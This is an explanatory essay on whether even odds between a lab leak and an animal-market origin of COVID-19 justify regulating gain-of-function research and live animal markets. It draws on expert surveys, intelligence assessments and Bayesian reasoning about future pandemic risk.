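# Whether even odds justify precautionary rules for gain-of-function research and live animal markets

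## The argument from even odds and the objection to it

The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes it, first turned up in Wuhan, a Chinese city that had both a market selling live wild animals and a research institute that kept bat coronaviruses. Some scientists think the virus passed to people from animals, most likely at the market, while others think it escaped from a laboratory. A United States Senate hearing was still divided on the question in July 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, told the political theorist Yascha Mounk in May 2026 that opinion was roughly split and that "there is no definitive evidence either way."

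Many people argue that since the virus may have come from either a laboratory or an animal market, governments should regulate both. This is the argument from even odds, where "even odds" means giving a claim and its denial a probability of about one half each. Critics raise the low-bar objection, that "it could be either" is too weak a ground for a law. The two sides disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts something. Part of this dispute predates the pandemic, since experts had already been arguing over risky virus research for years. Tony Mills points out in The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* that they will go on arguing whether or not anyone establishes where the virus came from.

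### The research and the markets

In its broad sense, gain-of-function research is any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property, usually through a genetic change. Most of it is harmless. *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues, 2023), a commentary that more than 150 virologists signed, gives the example of bacteria that make human insulin for people with diabetes. In the debate about pandemics, the term usually refers more narrowly to experiments that could make a pathogen (a microbe that causes disease) spread more easily or cause worse disease. Lipsitch calls this category small but particularly concerning.

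That category is hard to define. Warmbrod, Montague and Gronvall (2021), in *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, found that no single definition was widely accepted. They argued that the term, read literally, covers nearly all research on how microbes evolve, and that one broad reading would include the everyday work of diagnostic laboratories. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has since set a federal definition, under the label "dangerous gain-of-function research" (DGOF), and bars federal funding for research that meets it.

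Dual-use research is research meant to do good whose results or materials could also cause serious harm. An old example from outside biology is the chemistry of nitrogen fertilizer, which can also be used to make explosives. American officials apply the narrower label "dual-use research of concern" to work in the life sciences. Warmbrod and colleagues quote a definition that covers research reasonably expected to produce knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply, with broad consequences for health, crops, the environment or national security.

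The two categories overlap, but one concerns misuse and the other accidents. Misuse requires someone with bad intentions, who might steal a pathogen or learn from a published paper, while a moment of carelessness is enough to cause an accident. Warmbrod and colleagues observe that critics of gain-of-function research first feared misuse and shifted over time toward fearing accidents. The argument from even odds concerns accidents, because most people who suspect a laboratory in Wuhan suspect an accident there.

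At a live animal market, traders keep and sell live animals, sometimes wild ones, close to people. The term includes harmless cases, such as a fish stall with carp in a tank. Politicians tend to say "wet market," a broader term that also covers many places that sell only fresh meat, fish and vegetables. The concern is with wild mammals. Deseret News (2024) describes markets where traders sell and slaughter raccoon dogs and badgers for food or medicine. Such close contact lets a virus cross from animals to people, which biologists call zoonosis or spillover. Goodrum and colleagues list Ebola virus, influenza A and other coronaviruses among the viruses that have emerged this way.

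### Acting without knowing the origin

Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, gave the argument its best-known form on June 18, 2024, at the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Origins of COVID-19* hearing. After four scientists had disputed the evidence, Romney said he did not understand the passion, since nobody would ever be completely sure. Because the virus could have come from either a market or a laboratory, he said, "we know what action we need to take to protect from either." According to Reason's *In Congress, Debate Rages About How To Prevent the Next Lab Leak*, he proposed cleaning up the wet markets and tightening controls on laboratories. According to Deseret News, he also wanted to end funding for gain-of-function research and hold laboratories that receive research funding to international standards.

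Romney's reasoning does not depend on even odds. "It could have been either" is as true at ninety-ten as at fifty-fifty. He relied on the fact that neither explanation had been ruled out, and on an unstated belief that both remedies were worth having at whatever odds remained.

Two of the witnesses objected. Robert Garry, a virologist at Tulane University who had co-written an influential early paper against a laboratory origin, warned that a broad definition of gain-of-function research would "cripple the biomedical research enterprise." Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of such research, wanted the regulation but thought Romney was wrong to set the origin aside. He thought Congress would find the will to regulate virologists only after people accepted that a laboratory origin was a very real possibility. This is a claim about politics, and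 it can be true even if the case for regulation does not depend on the virus's origin.

The journalist Daniel Engber had made a bolder version of Romney's argument three years earlier in *If the Wuhan Lab Leak Theory Is Correct, What Happens Next?* (2021), writing that we know enough to call a laboratory origin possible, "and we should therefore act as though it's true." He thought further investigation might do harm by delaying reform or, if it pointed to animals, by reducing scientists' interest in laboratory safety. He also reported the microbiologist David Relman's observation that work on preventing spillovers will continue almost regardless of what anyone learns about Wuhan, because scientists already accept that animal viruses cause outbreaks. Relman expected little to change on laboratories without more specific evidence, so in practice the demand for proof falls mostly on the laboratory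 hypothesis.

In *We've Been Talking About the Lab-Leak Hypothesis All Wrong*, a *New York Times* column from early 2023, David Wallace-Wells asked readers to picture themselves before the pandemic and outside its party politics. They learn that a new virus will kill, by some estimates, more than 20 million people, and that some experts think it gives reason to worry about the safety of certain virus research. He asked how likely a laboratory accident would have to be to justify "a broad and public conversation about the safety of that research." He thought two standards familiar from the courts, proof beyond doubt and "more likely than not," were both too high. His answer was "as low as 5 percent, perhaps, or 1 percent or less." He was not sure the figure had to be above zero, given that several leading virologists had privately thought a leak plausible in early 2020.

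Wallace-Wells was asking about a conversation. Talking takes little effort and binds nobody, so a 1 percent chance of having found the cause of 20 million deaths justifies a great deal of it. A funding ban or a criminal statute imposes far greater burdens, and his figure does not justify either without some account of those burdens.

### The low-bar objection

Nobody seems to have written the objection out in full under that name, and it has no standard text. As a set of premises it comes to this:

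1. Laws coerce people, and they are hard to undo.
2. A government should coerce people only when it has positive evidence that what they do causes serious harm.
3. Even odds express a lack of such evidence.
4. A bar low enough for even odds to clear would license rules on almost anything.
5. So even odds about the origin of COVID-19 are not a sufficient ground for a law on laboratories or on markets.

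The closest published arguments come from virologists, though none is quite the same. Goodrum and colleagues wrote that there was no compelling evidence for a laboratory origin and that decisions about oversight of virology "should not be legislated." Greenfieldboyce (2023), in *Virologists defend their science as officials eye more oversight of risky experiments*, reported their worry that speculation about a Chinese laboratory was feeding calls for regulation. These virologists think the evidence favors an animal origin, so they do not consider the odds even. They want to keep the details away from legislators because the science is complicated, but they agree that some experiments carry more risk than benefit and that somebody should be able to stop them. The biologist David Bahry (2023), in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, disputed their account of the facts, arguing that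 the origin is unknown and that risky experiments have brought fewer benefits than the virologists imply.

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins and one of Warmbrod's co-authors, comes nearer to the objection in Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction*. She argues that the Trump administration based its 2025 restrictions on an origin story it could not prove and worded them so broadly that officials could use them to stop a high school biology class. She adds that scientists do not oppose oversight. Her complaint about breadth, like Garry's, is separate from the low bar, because a badly drafted rule can cover the insulin bacteria even when excellent evidence supports it, and a narrow, well-drafted rule can have almost no evidence behind it.

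The premise that laws are hard to undo fits statutes better than conditions on grants. Since 2014 the US government has introduced a funding pause, a review framework, new guidance, an executive order and the 2026 policy. Still, a rule can do damage that outlasts it, because a research team that loses its money may not re-form when the policy changes. Lipsitch, who favors strict limits on the riskiest work and admired much of the 2025 order as written, told Mounk that officials carrying it out had stopped studies that no reasonable person would think could cause a pandemic.

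The third premise, that even odds express a lack of evidence, fails to distinguish two states of mind. Someone who has never heard of Wuhan might say fifty-fifty out of ignorance, but so might a juror who has heard two credible witnesses contradict each other, and the juror has plenty of evidence. Lipsitch's description, "some circumstantial evidence in each direction," falls between the two. There is also a gap between the second premise and the third, because even odds concern a single past event, while evidence that an activity is dangerous can come from many sources, including earlier laboratory accidents and spillovers. Someone undecided about Wuhan could therefore still have good grounds for thinking laboratories or markets dangerous.

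The warning that such a bar would justify rules on almost anything is a strong reply to Engber. Almost every activity could possibly cause a catastrophe, and a government that treated each possibility as true would have to forbid most of modern life. The warning is a much weaker reply to the argument from even odds, because informed people would give very few activities a one-in-two chance of having already killed millions.

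Defenders of early action reply with a precautionary principle, meaning any rule that permits or requires action against a serious threat before anyone has proved it. They object above all to the demand for positive evidence of harm, because in this case the decisive evidence may be the next pandemic, when it would be too late to prevent it. They think a government should consider how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. People insure their houses because a fire would ruin them, even though the chance of one is far below even. Mounk.put to Lipsitch the further point that laboratory workers accept the dangers of their own job, but the thousands or millions who might die from an escaped virus had no say. Waiting for proof is also a decision, and bystanders bear the consequences if it turns out badly.

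The same reasoning applies to the restrictions. After the 2026 policy came out, Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, told reporters that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of taking "the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness" (Infection Control Today, 2026). If a canceled experiment would have led to a vaccine, canceling it has also led to deaths. Lipsitch answers that the money for a canceled experiment goes to the next most useful study, which may yield much of the same knowledge without the danger.

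### From a disputed origin to a rule

People on both sides tend to judge a law directly from a probability. This skips several intermediate judgments, which are easier to make in order.

The argument depends first on exactly which claim is at even odds. "It came from a laboratory" could mean that a researcher caught a natural virus from a sample, or that researchers had altered the virus beforehand. Only an altered virus would count directly against gain-of-function research. Laws can only prevent future pandemics, so the next steps are to convert the claim into a risk for the coming years and to estimate the harm. Pandemics probably have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the expected harm, so an average taken over ordinary outbreaks can badly mislead.

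The harm has to be weighed against the cost of the rule, in money and in lost research or livelihoods. Comparing the two gives a break-even probability, the probability of danger at which the rule's expected benefit equals its cost. If a rule costs 1 and would reliably avert a loss of 100, it breaks even at a probability of 1 in 100. How cautious a government should be also depends on a decision rule that someone has to choose, for instance to do what is best on average, or to guard against the worst case even when that costs more on average.

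A choice that passes on these terms must also satisfy the law. The standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before a court or agency may act on a claim, and the burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence falls short. The last step is to choose a measure. At one hearing, Romney asked for both tighter controls on laboratories and an end to gain-of-function funding. These have very different costs, and a probability that easily justifies inspections may be much too low to justify a ban.

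## Which claim is at even odds

When people call the odds even, they usually mean the odds that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is a claim about a single event in 2019. A legislator also needs to know how likely risky virus research is to cause a pandemic over, for example, the next twenty years, and whether the proposed rule would do more good than harm. People conflate these claims in public debate, although a person can believe any one of them and doubt the others.

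The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, included sampling trips in its definition of a laboratory-associated incident (ODNI, 2023). If investigators proved that a researcher from Wuhan had caught a natural virus while sampling bats in a cave, ODNI would therefore count this as a laboratory origin, even though no experiment was involved. If they instead traced the virus to a raccoon dog at the market, that finding would not change how safe laboratories are.

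Undark describes how analysts estimate the danger from laboratories. They count how often workers have left laboratories carrying infections such as tuberculosis, use epidemiological models to estimate the chance that such an infection would start a pandemic, and then estimate the deaths. A proven laboratory origin would raise a sensible estimate by some amount, but even odds that the origin was a laboratory do not imply even odds of a future accident.

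A high risk does not show that a given rule works. A ban on federal grants, for instance, does not cover privately funded laboratories. And a cheap, effective rule may be worth having even if the risk is small.

The odds also shrink when the claim becomes more specific. If the chance of a laboratory origin is one half, and the chance that a laboratory virus had been altered there is also one half, the chance that an altered virus caused the pandemic is one quarter. Many American intelligence analysts would put it lower. ODNI reported in 2023 that almost all the agencies thought nobody had genetically engineered the virus, and that most thought nobody had adapted it in a laboratory by, for example, passing it repeatedly through animals or cells.

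### The evidence for each origin

The case for a natural origin rests on where the early patients were and on how earlier viruses emerged. Bats carry many coronaviruses. Klepper (2025) reports in *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* that scientists think a bat virus most likely infected another species, probably raccoon dogs, civet cats or bamboo rats, and then people who handled or butchered those animals at a market in Wuhan. The biologist Michael Worobey and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2022 that the city's Huanan market was the early epicenter because the first known cases, including some with no known link to the market, clustered around it. The statisticians Dietrich Stoyan and Sung Nok Chiu replied that the statistics did not prove this. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market.

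The case for a laboratory origin starts with the outbreak's location. Wuhan is far from the bats that carry the closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2, but it is home to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied such viruses. Ebright (2024) told the Senate that Wuhan researchers had done extremely risky gain-of-function research on these viruses between 2015 and 2019. The institute was also a partner in DEFUSE, a 2018 research proposal that an American defense agency rejected. Medical Brief reports that many supporters of the laboratory hypothesis see the proposal as a blueprint for the virus. ODNI found that the institute's scientists had engineered SARS-like coronaviruses and had worked with such viruses at the second-lowest of four safety levels, despite warnings. Several of its researchers fell ill in the fall of 2019, but intelligence agencies concluded that the illnesses supported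 neither hypothesis, because many diseases could have caused the symptoms. ODNI knew of no accident at the institute that could have started the pandemic, and had no sign that the institute held the virus or a close ancestor beforehand.

Both cases lack the virus's direct ancestor. ODNI expected it to be more than 99 percent similar to SARS-CoV-2, but the closest relative known in 2023 was 96.8 percent similar. The Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), which advises the World Health Organization, reviewed the question again in its *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (June 2025). SAGO found that most of the available scientific evidence supports a natural origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information the group needed.

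### What experts and forecasters believe

Few scientists who have estimated the probability that COVID-19 had a natural origin or came from a research accident think the odds are even. *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) reports an anonymous survey conducted for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. The team invited 1,138 experts and got usable answers from 168 of them, in 47 countries. Nearly all were epidemiologists or virologists. To protect people from pressure by their governments, the team left out countries that Freedom House rates "not free," including China and Russia. On average, the experts gave a natural origin a probability of 77 percent and a research accident 21 percent. The median for a natural origin was higher, at 90 percent, because a minority who doubted it pulled the average down.

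Critics questioned the respondents' expertise. The team had included an invented paper in a list of real ones to check whether people were answering carefully, and a third of respondents said they knew it. Only 22 percent knew of DEFUSE. Gilles Demaneuf, a data scientist who defends the laboratory hypothesis, concluded that at least 78 percent were "very badly informed," according to Medical Brief. Seth Baum, who co-wrote the survey, replied that people's familiarity with the papers did not correlate significantly with their views on the origin. The 77 percent is also a rough figure because the response rate was 15 percent and the team let experts recommend other experts, who may have tended to agree with them.

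The team asked separately how likely a laboratory accident was to cause the next pandemic. Virologists put the chance at 8 percent on average and epidemiologists at 21 percent, although the two groups did not differ significantly on where COVID-19 came from. The chance of a laboratory pandemic in a given period also depends on how often pandemics happen, so neither figure measures it.

The experts also considered how their views would change if the origin were settled. If it turned out to be a research accident, 42 percent would think a research accident more likely to cause the next pandemic than they do now, 47 percent would not change their minds, and 11 percent would think it less likely, perhaps because they expected laboratories to become more careful. About three-quarters would change their views on how to prevent the first human infections, compared with 46 percent if the origin turned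 out to be natural. The origin therefore affects what many experts think about rules, though plenty of them wanted stricter rules anyway. Among the 83 who left general comments, the most common recommendation was tighter control over the handling of dangerous pathogens, with 18 mentions. Ten people warned against safety measures that would stifle research.

John Halstead, the philosopher who had the idea for the survey, also commissioned a forecast from 54 "superforecasters," people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports that after ten weeks of discussion they put a natural origin at 74 percent and a research accident at 25 percent. The 25 percent covers infection with an engineered virus, infection with a natural virus in a laboratory, and infection during fieldwork, so it is not an estimate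 for gain-of-function research alone.

### The intelligence agencies

American intelligence agencies are more evenly divided than the scientists. CBS News' *Intelligence agencies unlikely to find origins of COVID-19 without cooperation from China* reported that in 2021 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, thought with low confidence that the virus had a natural origin. The FBI favored a laboratory origin with moderate confidence. Three other agencies could not decide, and some of their analysts thought the two explanations equally likely. By 2023 the Department of Energy also favored a laboratory origin, with low confidence and for different reasons than the FBI.

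The CIA, which had been undecided, moved to the laboratory side in January 2025, again with low confidence. Klepper reported that it had reached this view by reanalyzing existing intelligence, not from anything new. Under ODNI's *ICD 203*, the directive that sets standards for intelligence analysis, analysts must state how likely something is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that judgment, which can depend on the number and quality of their sources. The CIA's "low confidence" therefore means that it considers the evidence poor, though it still thinks a laboratory origin is more likely than a natural one.

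Germany's foreign intelligence service was more confident. It put the chance of a research accident at 50 to 80 percent based on public information and 80 to 95 percent after adding classified material, according to *German Intel Assessment Compared to US Agencies*, an online commentary by a supporter of the laboratory hypothesis.

In June 2026 ODNI released two sets of documents. A lawsuit by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for government transparency, produced a National Intelligence Council memo from January 2025. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* reports that the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy then favored a laboratory origin, while four agencies and the Council still favored a natural one. Two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgments because of new reporting, but censors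 had blacked out which agencies and why. In the covering letter, ODNI (2026) listed seven other agencies and departments that had withheld material. The public therefore knows how the agencies were divided but has seen only part of their reasoning.

Two days after that letter, Tulsi Gabbard, the departing director of national intelligence, released another 67 documents under the ODNI headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Anthony Fauci had led the government institute that funded some of the coronavirus research in Wuhan. DiResta (2026) went through the documents in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove* and found nothing connecting that research to the virus that caused the pandemic. Much of the material had been public for years. The headline is therefore a poor reason to change one's estimate of the origin.

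In one new document among the 67, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory judged in May 2020 that all the conditions for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus were present in Wuhan. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, the analysts gave "equal weight" to three scenarios: the leak of a modified virus, the leak of a natural virus, and natural emergence. They did not conclude that a leak had happened.

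### Two ways to arrive at one half

The person who has never heard of Wuhan and the juror with two credible witnesses may both say fifty-fifty, but they differ in how much evidence they have. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes distinguished a claim's probability, which depends on which way the evidence points, from its "weight", the amount of relevant evidence. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

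Keynes gave the example of two urns. You know that one holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and you know nothing about the proportions in the other. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half from either urn, but the judgment about the first has more weight. If you draw ten white balls in a row from the first urn, putting each ball back afterwards, you should still put the chance of another at one half, but if you draw them from the second, you should raise it to 11 in 12, assuming you began by treating every proportion as equally likely.

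This distinction helps explain how scientists in the expert survey could hold strong opinions on the origin when 51 percent of them said that major gaps remained in the research. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson raised this question in *Specialist Opinion*. A person who has drawn only three balls from the unknown urn, all white, can reasonably expect a fourth white ball and still want to see many more draws. The survey's probabilities don't show how much evidence each expert thought there was.

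The one half for the unknown urn comes from what Keynes called the principle of indifference, which assigns several possibilities the same probability if you have no reason to favor any of them. But the answer depends on how you list the possibilities, even when the evidence is the same. If the Livermore analysts' "equal weight" meant equal probability, each scenario gets one third and a laboratory origin gets two thirds, because two of the three scenarios involve a laboratory. IBTimes UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci* described the same assessment as an equal split between laboratory and natural origins, which gives a laboratory origin one half. Dividing natural emergence into spillover from raccoon dogs, civets and bamboo rats would make five scenarios and reduce the probability of a laboratory origin to two fifths. Keynes tried to repair the principle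 by restricting it to possibilities that nobody can divide further into others of the same kind, but one can nearly always divide the ways a virus might emerge.

Some philosophers and statisticians conclude that a person with very little evidence should not give a single probability. They represent that person's belief as a range, called an imprecise probability. For the urn with equal numbers, the chance of white is exactly 0.5, while for the unknown urn it might be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. A range shows how little someone knows, but it makes decisions harder. For example, if a rule is worth having at any probability above 0.3, a range from 0.1 to 0.9 does not settle whether to adopt it.

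The philosopher Adam Elga made a sharper objection in 2010, using two bets on the same claim. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and bet B does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But someone whose range runs from 0.1 to 0.8 can find a reason to refuse each one, because bet A has an expected value of minus $5 at 0.8 and bet B has an expected value of minus $7.50 at 0.1. Many versions of the theory allow this person to turn down both bets, one after the other, and miss the certain $5.

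Senator Romney's proposal to regulate both laboratories and markets is somewhat like this pair of bets. A government that is very unsure about the pandemic's origin could find a reason to reject each rule when considering it separately, even though one of them would have addressed the actual cause. The comparison is imperfect because the rules would guard against future pandemics, which may start differently from the last one.

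### Averages that hide two camps

A group's average estimate may be near 50 percent even though nobody in the group holds that estimate. If half of the group puts the probability of a laboratory origin at 95 percent and the other half puts it at 5 percent, the average is 50 percent, though everyone thinks the evidence is strong.

The real groups lean toward a natural origin on average, but their members are similarly divided. Only nine of the 168 surveyed experts put the probability of a natural origin at about 50 percent, while 42 put it at 96 percent or higher and 14 at 25 percent or lower. The superforecasters exchanged more than 750 comments and still ended up in two clusters, with ten of the 54 favoring a research accident. They mostly agreed on how often viruses spill over from animals, but disagreed about whether Chinese officials were covering up an accident or behaving as an authoritarian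 government would in any crisis. ODNI likewise attributed the agencies' split largely to differences in how they weighed intelligence reports against scientific publications.

The camps sound even more certain in public. Ebright claimed that a large preponderance of the evidence pointed to a laboratory. *The harms of promoting the lab leak hypothesis for SARS-CoV-2 origins* (2024), a review in the *Journal of Virology*, claimed that the "preponderance of scientific evidence" supported a natural origin. In 2025, the White House titled its account *Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19*.

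An outsider who trusts both camps equally will reasonably put the probability near one half, like a juror who has heard credible witnesses on both sides.

### Which kind the low-bar objection attacks

The low-bar objection assumes that even odds reflect a lack of evidence. This is true when the probability of one half comes from indifference. Anyone can assign that probability to a claim they know nothing about, and can get a different number by dividing up the possibilities differently, so it gives a law very little support. The objection is much weaker when the probability is one half because the evidence is balanced. A critic can still say that balanced evidence is too weak to justify a law, but then has to explain why the bar should be higher.

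There is a lot of evidence on COVID-19's origin, but little of it is diagnostic, intelligence analysts' term for evidence that helps tell one explanation from another. The illnesses at the Wuhan institute are a typical example. People have argued about them for years, but the intelligence agencies think they favor neither explanation.

A government has good reason to wait for better evidence when that evidence is on its way, but here it may never come. The agencies said in 2021 that they were unlikely to settle the question without new information or more help from China. DiResta describes notes from a briefing that year in which Fauci worried that the rapid cleanup of the market had destroyed key evidence. American records may still add evidence. In November 2026, a retired CIA officer was disputing ODNI's claim that it could release no more of them (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges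 secrecy over COVID origins records*).

The objection is stronger against people who apply the odds for one claim to another. Someone who has followed the debate may have good reasons for putting the probability of a laboratory origin at 50 percent. If the same person also puts the chance that a laboratory will cause a pandemic by 2050 at 50 percent, because they don't know, that figure comes from indifference. So does a fifty-fifty guess about whether a particular ban would help. Accident records, epidemiological models and estimates of cost bear on those claims, and someone who hasn't looked at them isn't justified in quoting even odds.

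## What one pandemic's origin says about the next

In 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander worked out what a one-half chance of a laboratory origin implies for future pandemics, and concluded that it implies very little. He called his short calculation "fake Bayesian math." Bayesian reasoning expresses beliefs as probabilities and uses Bayes' theorem to revise them when evidence comes in. Alexander made up the numbers, so they do not measure the danger, but the calculation shows how much a single event should change an estimate.

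### Alexander's calculation

Suppose that before COVID-19 you thought two theories were equally likely. In the first, laboratory leaks are common, and the chance that one causes a pandemic in any given decade is 33 percent. In the second, leaks are rare, and the chance is 10 percent. Your estimate for the next decade would have been the average, 21.5 percent.

Now suppose investigators prove that a laboratory caused COVID-19. A laboratory pandemic was 3.3 times as likely if leaks are common as if they are rare, so the odds that leaks are common rise from even to 3.3 to 1. That is a probability of 33/43, or about 77 percent. Weighting the two theories by their new probabilities raises your estimate for the next decade to 27.7 percent.

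If investigators prove instead that the virus came from an animal, you have seen a decade with no laboratory pandemic, which had a 67 percent chance if leaks are common and a 90 percent chance if they are rare. The probability that leaks are common falls to 67/157, or about 43 percent, and your estimate falls to 19.8 percent. The change is smaller because a decade without a laboratory pandemic was the more likely result whether leaks are common or rare.

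At even odds on the origin, your estimate rises by only 2.2 points, to about 23.7 percent, halfway between the two results.

Alexander concluded that anyone who would ban dangerous virology at a 28 percent chance per decade should probably ban it at 20 percent too. Likewise, anyone who thinks 20 percent is too low to justify a ban should probably think the same of 28 percent. The pandemic's origin changes the decision only for someone whose threshold lies between the two figures.

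Other beliefs about the origin also make little difference. The experts in the 2024 survey gave a research accident 21 percent on average, which leaves the estimate unchanged at 21.5 percent. *What do the smartest people think?* reports that Alexander was later "at 90-10 zoonosis," which gives 20.6 percent. A 95 percent chance of a laboratory origin, the top of the German intelligence service's range, raises the estimate to only 27.3 percent. Even odds raise it only because 50 percent is more than the 21.5 percent chance you had already given to a laboratory pandemic in that decade.

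People who say fifty-fifty because they know nothing about the subject have learned nothing from Wuhan, so they have no reason to raise their estimate.

### Why the starting beliefs matter

Alexander's imaginary Bayesian was already worried about laboratories, since even the more reassuring theory implied a laboratory pandemic about once a century. Many people in 2019 would have found that rate absurd. Suppose someone thought the chance of a laboratory pandemic per decade was equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.1 percent. Their estimate starts at about 10 percent and roughly doubles after a proven leak, because a leak all but rules out the 0.1 percent figure. The last row below is for a stronger skeptic, who gave the 20 percent figure only one chance in ten.

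| Chance of a laboratory pandemic per decade | Initial probability of the higher theory | Starting estimate | After a proven leak | After a disproof | At even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% or 10% | 1/2 | 21.5% | 27.7% | 19.8% | 23.7% |
| 20% or 0.1% | 1/2 | 10.1% | 19.9% | 8.9% | 14.4% |
| 20% or 0.1% | 1/10 | 2.1% | 19.1% | 1.7% | 10.4% |

These changes follow a general formula. If the starting estimate is *m* and the variance between the theories is *v*, a proven leak adds *v*/*m* and a disproof subtracts *v*/(1 − *m*). For two equally likely theories, *v* is the square of half the distance between them. In Alexander's example that is 0.115², or about 0.013, and dividing by 0.215 gives the rise of about 6 points. A proven leak therefore raises the estimate most for people who thought the danger was probably small but were very unsure about it.

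Even odds on the origin multiply the strong skeptic's estimate by five, but the skeptic should also need strong evidence to reach even odds. They began with odds of about 47 to 1 against a laboratory pandemic in the decade, so they need evidence, including the pandemic itself, that is about 47 times as likely if one happened as if it did not. In Alexander's original example, evidence less than four times as likely is enough. Alexander compared this to eyewitness reports, which are enough to make us believe in a yellow car but not in a UFO. He also warned that demanding stronger evidence for less likely claims is risky in practice, since people can use this rule to dismiss evidence they should take seriously.

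The historical record should narrow the range of reasonable starting beliefs, but people disagree about how much of it is relevant. If you start with Alexander's two theories and then see four decades without a laboratory pandemic, your estimate falls from 21.5 to 15.4 percent. A proven leak in the fifth decade brings it back to 21.6 percent. But the older decades may be a poor guide to modern laboratories. The forecasters surveyed by Good Judgment noted that the gene-editing tool CRISPR was only 12 years old, and that nobody had yet established how often leaks happen in the age of synthetic biology. The less the old record applies, the more a single recent leak should change the estimate.

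### Evidence about laboratories in general

Averaging the results for a leak and for no leak is an example of Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule for learning from evidence that leaves you uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates it with a gambler who believes that a horse called Mudrunner does well on muddy courses. When she sees dark clouds, she becomes more confident that the course will be muddy, and so that Mudrunner will win. Her opinion of how the horse runs on mud or on dry ground stays the same.

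Applied to COVID-19, the rule assumes, often wrongly, that evidence from Wuhan affects your view of laboratories only by making a leak there more or less likely. For instance, the Wuhan institute's weak precautions with SARS-like viruses are a reason to think leaks are common even if this virus came from the market. If those precautions led you to raise the probability that leaks are common, given a natural origin, from 43 to 60 percent, your estimate in that case would be 23.8 percent, as high as the original even-odds figure. A single fact about safety practices can therefore matter as much as the dispute over the origin.

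The statistician William Briggs makes a related objection in *How Not To Think Like A Bayesian Rationalist*, a scornful reply to Alexander. He argues against treating the discovery of a leak as one data point, because it would consist of many facts, and people would revise their other assumptions as they learned them. This is a fair criticism of the arithmetic, but it weakens Alexander's conclusion less, because many of those facts, such as how carefully laboratories work, are worth knowing whether or not a laboratory caused COVID-19.

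The encyclopedia also describes the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg's objection to Jeffrey's rule. When a jelly bean looks red to you, you become more confident that it is red. If you then learn that the lighting is deceptive, you lose some of that confidence, although learning about the lighting before you looked would not have changed your view of the color. Jeffrey's rule cannot reproduce this pattern. Some of the evidence on COVID-19 is similar. Chinese secrecy may make a leak seem more likely until you learn that the government is just as secretive in other crises. Two people can both be at even odds, but new evidence may change one person's estimate much more easily than the other's.

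### A new danger and an old one

The economist Alex Tabarrok (2025), in *What Follows from Lab Leak?*, argued that the origin does matter, because learning that the virus came from a laboratory should raise our estimate of the total risk of pandemics. He reasoned that the estimated risk from laboratories would rise by more than the estimated risk from natural spillover would fall. Everyone already knew that animals cause pandemics, so one case more or less hardly changes that estimate, whereas a laboratory pandemic reveals a comparatively new source of risk.

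Suppose the chance of a natural pandemic is 20 percent per decade, and the chance of a laboratory one is equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.1 percent. The chance of a pandemic from at least one source is then 28 percent per decade. Proof that a past pandemic came from a laboratory would raise that figure to 36 percent, while proof of a natural origin would lower it only to 27 percent. If the two origins are equally likely, the figure is about 32 percent.

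Tabarrok and Alexander can agree on all of this arithmetic. They differ over how surprising a laboratory pandemic would be, which depends on who is estimating. Laboratory safety was already an issue before the pandemic, as a commentary in War on the Rocks observed, so a biosafety expert would learn less from a leak than a legislator who had never thought about the subject.

Tabarrok also argued that the research in Wuhan was not unusual, and that perhaps 500 to 1,000 laboratories worldwide could make a virus capable of killing 20 million people. If he is right, a proven leak would be a warning about all of them. But this part of the argument holds only if researchers had altered the virus.

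Scientists who favor a natural origin sometimes draw a similar lesson from it. Holmes, Rambaut and colleagues (2025) wrote that the likely jump from animals to people "highlights the very real risk we increasingly face." The risk is real, but on Tabarrok's reasoning COVID-19 adds little evidence of it, because SARS had already shown that a coronavirus could pass from animals to people and spread internationally. By the same reasoning, proof of a laboratory origin would weaken the case for regulating live animal markets only slightly.

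### Dramatic events and political coordination

Alexander thought the origin could still matter politically. People who want a reform often fail to act because each doubts that enough others will join. A dramatic event gives them an occasion to act together, because everyone can see that everyone else has noticed it. Alexander's example was the Harvey Weinstein scandal. Hollywood insiders already knew that abuse was widespread, so they learned little from the scandal, but it convinced people who wanted to do something about the abuse that a campaign could now succeed.

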